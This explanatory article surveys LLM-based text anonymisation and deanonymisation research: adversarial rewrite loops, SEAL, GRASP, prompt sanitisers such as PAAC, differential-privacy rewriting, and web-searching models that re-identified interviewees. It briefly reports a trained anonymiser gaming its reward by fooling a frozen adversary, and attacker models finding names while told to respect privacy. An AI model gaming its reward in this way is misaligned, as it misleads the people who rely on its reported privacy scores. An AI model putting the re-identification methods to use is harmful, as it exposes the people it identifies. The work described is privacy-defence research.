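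A text may also reveal a private fact that no single word states. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who walked over to see the "left shark" after their final exams. The comment names no place, but the left shark was a dancer at the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, so the writer probably lived there. Standard tools, which look for details such as names and addresses, find nothing to remove. In another example, the writer was 9 when the first iPhone came out and is now 25. A tool that deletes only one of these facts has found half of the sensitive text, but the remaining fact still reveals the writer's age.

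### One model guesses and another rewrites

Staab and colleagues' solution, adversarial anonymisation, gives two roles to large language models:

1. The adversary reads the text, guesses each attribute on a list, such as age or occupation, and explains its reasoning.
2. The anonymiser receives the text with those guesses and reasons, and rewrites the parts that gave the attributes away.
3. The adversary attacks the new version, and the cycle repeats until it can't infer anything on the list or a set number of rounds has passed.

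Later systems add a judge that scores how much of the original meaning remains, so the user can stop rewriting when too much has been lost.

Suppose someone posts the comment "Double shift on the ward, then the school gates by half three. I was doing my A-levels when Diana died, and my knees know it." The adversary infers a hospital worker in Britain, aged about 47. The anonymiser changes "on the ward" to "at work" and "when Diana died" to "in the nineties". In the second round, the adversary still infers Britain from "A-levels" and "half three", and an age between the mid-forties and mid-fifties. The anonymiser then rewrites the comment as "Long day at work, then off to collect my kid. I'm not young any more, and my knees know it." This hides the occupation and country, and leaves only a vague idea of age. Another round could remove the mentions of the child and the knees, but then the writer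 would have little reason to post the comment.

Staab and colleagues tested the method on the comments of 426 Reddit users, using GPT-4 both to infer the attributes and to rewrite the comments. GPT-4 correctly inferred 86.7% of the attributes from the original comments, 66.3% after Microsoft's Azure anonymiser had masked the comments, and 41.6% after five rounds of the loop. In a separate study, 50 participants rated the loop's output at 0.89 for readability and 0.73 for preserving meaning, compared with 0.38 and 0.47 for Azure's.

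The remaining 41.6% partly reflects what anyone could guess without the comments. If someone discusses shades of lipstick, the adversary will guess that they are a woman and usually be right, even if the anonymiser has removed all direct evidence. The loop also hid specific facts better than general ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 could still name the country in 46% of cases but the city in only 1%.

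### Feedback in words instead of gradients

The loop has the same opposed roles as generative adversarial privacy (GAP), but the adversary's feedback is an explanation, such as "half three is a British expression", instead of a numerical loss. Usually neither model is trained. When GPT-4 rewrote the comments without this feedback, five rounds gave less privacy than two rounds with it.

GAP must be trained on a dataset, whereas a language model can work on a single comment because it has already learned from its training text who tends to say "half three". The model's stereotypes then serve as an assumed distribution and can be wrong in the same way. GAP also enforces a numerical limit on distortion, while the loop only instructs the model to change as little as possible.

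Some variants restore parts of GAP that the loop omits. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) optimises the anonymiser's instructions to suit stated privacy and utility requirements, without changing the model's weights. *IncogniText* (2024) rewrites the text to suggest a chosen false value, much as Martinsson and colleagues gave a face a random expression.

### Anonymisers that run on the user's device

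Sending a private comment to GPT-4 for anonymisation reveals it to the company that runs the model. Kim, Jeon and Shin (2025) avoid this in *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* with SEAL, a model small enough to run locally. They had GPT-4o run the anonymisation loop on comments by invented people, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate the successful rewrites. They also trained it to act as the adversary and the judge, so it can evaluate its own rewrites.

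Azure left the test sentence "Debugging life like it's faulty code!" unchanged, although it suggests that the writer is a programmer. SEAL changed it to "Figuring things out like they're puzzles to be solved!" GPT-4 inferred 62.5% of attributes from the original comments of 25 people who were not in SEAL's training data, 43.4% after the loop run by GPT-4o, and 26.3% after three rounds of rewriting by SEAL.

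Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, go further with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several rewrites of each comment and learns to favour those with the highest scores. A frozen copy of the model acts as the adversary. The privacy score is

0.7 · (share of attributes hidden) + 0.3 · (1 − the adversary's average confidence in its remaining guesses).

This makes up 90% of the total, and a utility score makes up the other 10%. A rewrite fails outright if its utility is too low, or if it is less than half or more than twice the original length.

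The scoring penalises a rewrite when the adversary guesses confidently, even if the guess is wrong. When Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh penalised only correct guesses, the model learned to disguise clues just enough to make the frozen adversary guess wrong. GLM-5, a stronger model used for testing, could still infer attributes from many of the disguised clues. On a harder set of comments, whose clues lie in the context, it inferred 43.0% of attributes, compared with 37.7% under the original scoring.

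The table shows GLM-5's results for SEAL and GRASP at their most private settings. A second GLM-5 score, from 0 to 1, measures how much of the meaning survived.

| Method | Attributes inferred, ordinary comments | Meaning kept | Attributes inferred, harder comments | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 1.00 | 78.1% | 1.00 |
| Azure | 61.0% | 0.94 | 73.4% | 0.90 |
| Loop run by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 0.76 | 45.4% | 0.68 |
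| SEAL | 24.4% | 0.47 | 36.9% | 0.45 |
| GRASP | 19.5% | 0.42 | 33.2% | 0.36 |

GRASP hides the most but also changes the meaning the most. Its overall utility score on ordinary comments, 0.68, is higher than its score for meaning alone. The overall score averages meaning with readability and the absence of invented content, so a fluent sentence with a different meaning can still score fairly well.

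### Hiding details from a cloud model

People also reveal personal details in requests to cloud models. A prompt sanitiser on their device can replace these details before sending the request. The user can keep a list of the replacements and restore the real values in the reply, unlike someone who publishes a comment. According to the overview in *PromptGraph* (2026), HaS works this way, while ProSan weighs each word's privacy risk against its importance to the request.

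Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) compare four approaches in *PAAC*. The first uses standard software to find and mask items on a fixed list of types, such as dates and names. The second, PAPILLON, has a small local model paraphrase the whole request. The third, PRISM, finds items much as the first does but replaces them using differentially private noise. The fourth, their own system PAAC, uses a local model to pick out whatever the user's privacy policy covers, then replaces each item with a label for its role.

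Suppose Alice has $1,234 in the bank and owes $1,000 in rent. PAAC sends the cloud model the labels BALANCE and RENT. The cloud model returns an instruction to subtract RENT from BALANCE, and the device computes the right answer, $234. If the sanitiser had instead changed the amounts to $1,500 and $980, the cloud model might have done the subtraction itself and returned $520.

The table shows results for two kinds of puzzle. The sanitiser has to hide the numbers in arithmetic problems and the names in questions about how people are related. Leakage is the share of these numbers and names that reached the cloud unaltered.

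| Method | Arithmetic, correct answers | Numbers leaked | Relationships, correct answers | Names leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 86.0% | 9.7% | 67.7% | 39.4% |
| PAPILLON | 50.7% | 78.2% | 60.0% | 94.1% |
| PRISM | 42.0% | 16.0% | 32.0% | 41.5% |
| PAAC | 99.3% | 13.4% | 70.3% | 0.0% |

The fixed list worked well for numbers, which are easy to recognise. But in a question about Clarence, his granddaughter Emily and her brother Michael, it masked only Michael. It also has no category for items such as order numbers. PAPILLON can follow any policy, but nothing forces its paraphrase to leave out a name, and its small local model often copied the request almost word for word.

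PAAC reduces its dependence on the local model by using it only to propose replacements. An ordinary program makes the replacements and keeps a permanent record of them, so once PAAC has recorded a name, it stays hidden for the rest of the conversation. In 115 simulated customer-service tasks under the strictest policy, PAAC completed 58.5% and leaked 16.2% of private items, while the fixed list completed 28.4% and leaked 51.5%. Protection still reduced task completion, since PAAC completed 89.8% of the tasks without it.

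These leakage figures count only exact copies, so the left-shark comment would score zero for location because it never names the city. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) argues more broadly that sanitising misses what the context reveals. A trial in *SurrogateShield* (2026), a system that replaces real details with invented ones, has the same limit. A Claude model tried to recover the original details from 100 altered messages and failed every time, but the trial did not test what else the messages revealed about their writers.

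### What ε covers in a text

PRISM's ε covers only the sensitive items that the software finds. Yuan and colleagues prove that if a sanitiser finds a share r of the sensitive items and leaves the rest of the text unchanged, a share of at least 1 − r leaks, whatever it does to the ones it found. If it misses two names out of ten, those two reach the cloud unaltered even at ε = 0. In their experiment with the relationship puzzles, about 41% of names leaked at every ε from 0.5 to 8.

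Other methods avoid this gap by randomising the whole text, but their ε values aren't directly comparable. As *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (2026) explains, DP-BART adds noise to a numerical representation of a sentence, and its ε applies to the whole sentence. DP-Prompt and DP-MLM choose each token (a word or part of a word) at random, and their ε applies to a single token. Under basic composition, rewriting a 20-token sentence at ε = 10 per token gives the sentence an ε of 200.

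Even this weak guarantee can make the text unreadable. DP-Prompt, described in *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026), has a local language model paraphrase the text and picks each token with the exponential mechanism. The mechanism favours tokens the model rates highly, but in its standard form the best token can be at most e^(ε/2) times as likely as the worst. At ε = 10, this factor is 148. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the best one can then have a probability of at most 0.3%, so the output is close to random words. At ε = 30, the factor is about 3.3 million and sentences can start to make sense, but the guarantee then allows one token to shift an adversary's odds by a factor of ten trillion.

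A low ε per token doesn't necessarily hide the writer either. *Spend Your Budget Wisely* (2025) tests attacks that try to identify who wrote Yelp reviews, which scored 96 out of 100 on the original text. The reviews were then rewritten with 1-Diffractor, a word-replacement method, at ε = 0.1 per token, or about 18 per review. An adversary trained on original reviews scored 42 on the rewritten ones, but an adversary trained on rewritten reviews scored 81. The paper also uses context within differential privacy, by dividing the same total ε unevenly among the tokens. For DP-BART with a total ε of 1,000, this lowered the score of the adversary trained on rewritten reviews from 61 to 37.

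*On the Impact of Noise in Differentially Private Text Rewriting* (2025) finds that DP-BART's output is far from the original in wording and meaning even when ε is large. The paper argues that the weak guarantees given by a large ε achieve "DP in name" only. PrivFill, a similar method without noise, protected the writers slightly less well in tests but preserved more of the meaning.

### Adversaries that search the web

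An adversary with a search engine can look for the person's name instead of guessing their age or job. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after redacting some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, gave the scientists' interviews to commercially available models that could search the web. Of the 24 interviews that mentioned published work, the models matched six to specific publications, for under $0.50 and in about four minutes per interview. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

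*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tests a new anonymiser, AURA, on 53 of the interviews that such attacks could link to a person or small group. A model with web access first lists the details in each interview that could identify the speaker. These may go well beyond the usual eight attributes, such as age and occupation. Staab and colleagues' loop then identifies the phrases to change. AURA goes back to the original interview, generates several sets of replacements for just those phrases, and picks the set that leaks least.

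The table shows how many speakers GPT-5.4-mini, the most successful of three attackers, could still identify. To measure usefulness, the researchers paired each fact about a speaker with each fact about how they use AI, and counted the pairs that a reader could still recover. The ε values are per token.

| Method | Identified, out of 53 | Pairs of facts recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio, which masks names and similar items | 40 | 95.6% |
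| One rewrite with detailed instructions | 33 | 96.5% |
| Staab and colleagues' loop | 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, usual eight attributes | 14 | 72.7% |
| AURA, details chosen for each interview | 6 | 72.0% |
| DP-MLM, ε = 10 | 0 | 0.0% |
| DP-MLM, ε = 50 | 5 | 51.2% |
| DP-MLM, ε = 140 | 10 | 59.3% |

Choosing the details for each interview more than halved the number of people identified and left the text almost as useful. The improvement came from better knowledge of what the adversary could use. The margins of error are wide because there were only 53 interviews, and nobody has confirmed the identities with the speakers. DP-MLM at ε = 50 protected about as many people as AURA but lost far more information. Its formal guarantee was also negligible, since ε for a 1,000-token interview would add up to 50,000.

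AURA sometimes changes facts as well as removing them. In one interview, it described someone nearing the end of a doctorate as having recently finished a research project. Human raters found no false information in 87% of the rewritten passages they assessed.

### Whether a safe text stays safe

Staab and colleagues acknowledge that defeating GPT-4 doesn't guarantee anonymity against a more capable adversary. Any defence tested on a simulated adversary has this limitation, but it is worse for published text because nobody can recall the text and every later model can attack it. Attackers also gain more evidence over time. Some of the scientists in Anthropic's interviews described work still under review, and Li points out that those interviews may become identifiable when the papers appear.

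The most direct test would take texts that defeated one generation of models and attack them with the next, but none of these studies does quite that. Li and colleagues repeated some attacks on identical rewritten interviews two to three months later, but with the same models. Of the 51 outcomes, 4 changed, compared with 3 of 51 when they repeated attacks on the same day. This suggests that a few more months of web content made little difference, but it doesn't show how a stronger model would do.

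When GPT-4.1 rewrote the text using Staab and colleagues' loop, the three newer attacker models each identified 10 to 12 people. After Presidio's masking, they each identified 26 to 40, so Presidio's protection was weaker and depended much more on which model attacked it.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) built a larger test from 822 invented interviews, each based on public information about a real person whose identity is known. It attacked the interviews with 15 combinations of models and settings. The people had all introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, which makes them easier to find than most. In a sample of interviews whose subjects the models could identify, at least one attacker still succeeded in 85.3% after names and similar items were masked.

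Replacing true details with plausible false ones halved the attackers' average accuracy. But several of the models that reason at length before answering detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. Methods like IncogniText may therefore be less effective against such models, because they depend on the adversary accepting the false clue.

Telling the attacking model to respect privacy reduced accuracy more, from 75.1% to 21.6%. However, in 37% of the responses that withheld the name, the model had already found it while searching. Three models each identified between 15% and 28% of the people from memory, without searching. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the privacy instruction, so it protects people only from users who don't control the model.

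A differential privacy guarantee also covers future adversaries, but it is very weak at the values of ε that leave a text readable. The protection that DP-MLM gave at ε = 50 is therefore also only an empirical result against three models, and a stronger model might overcome it.
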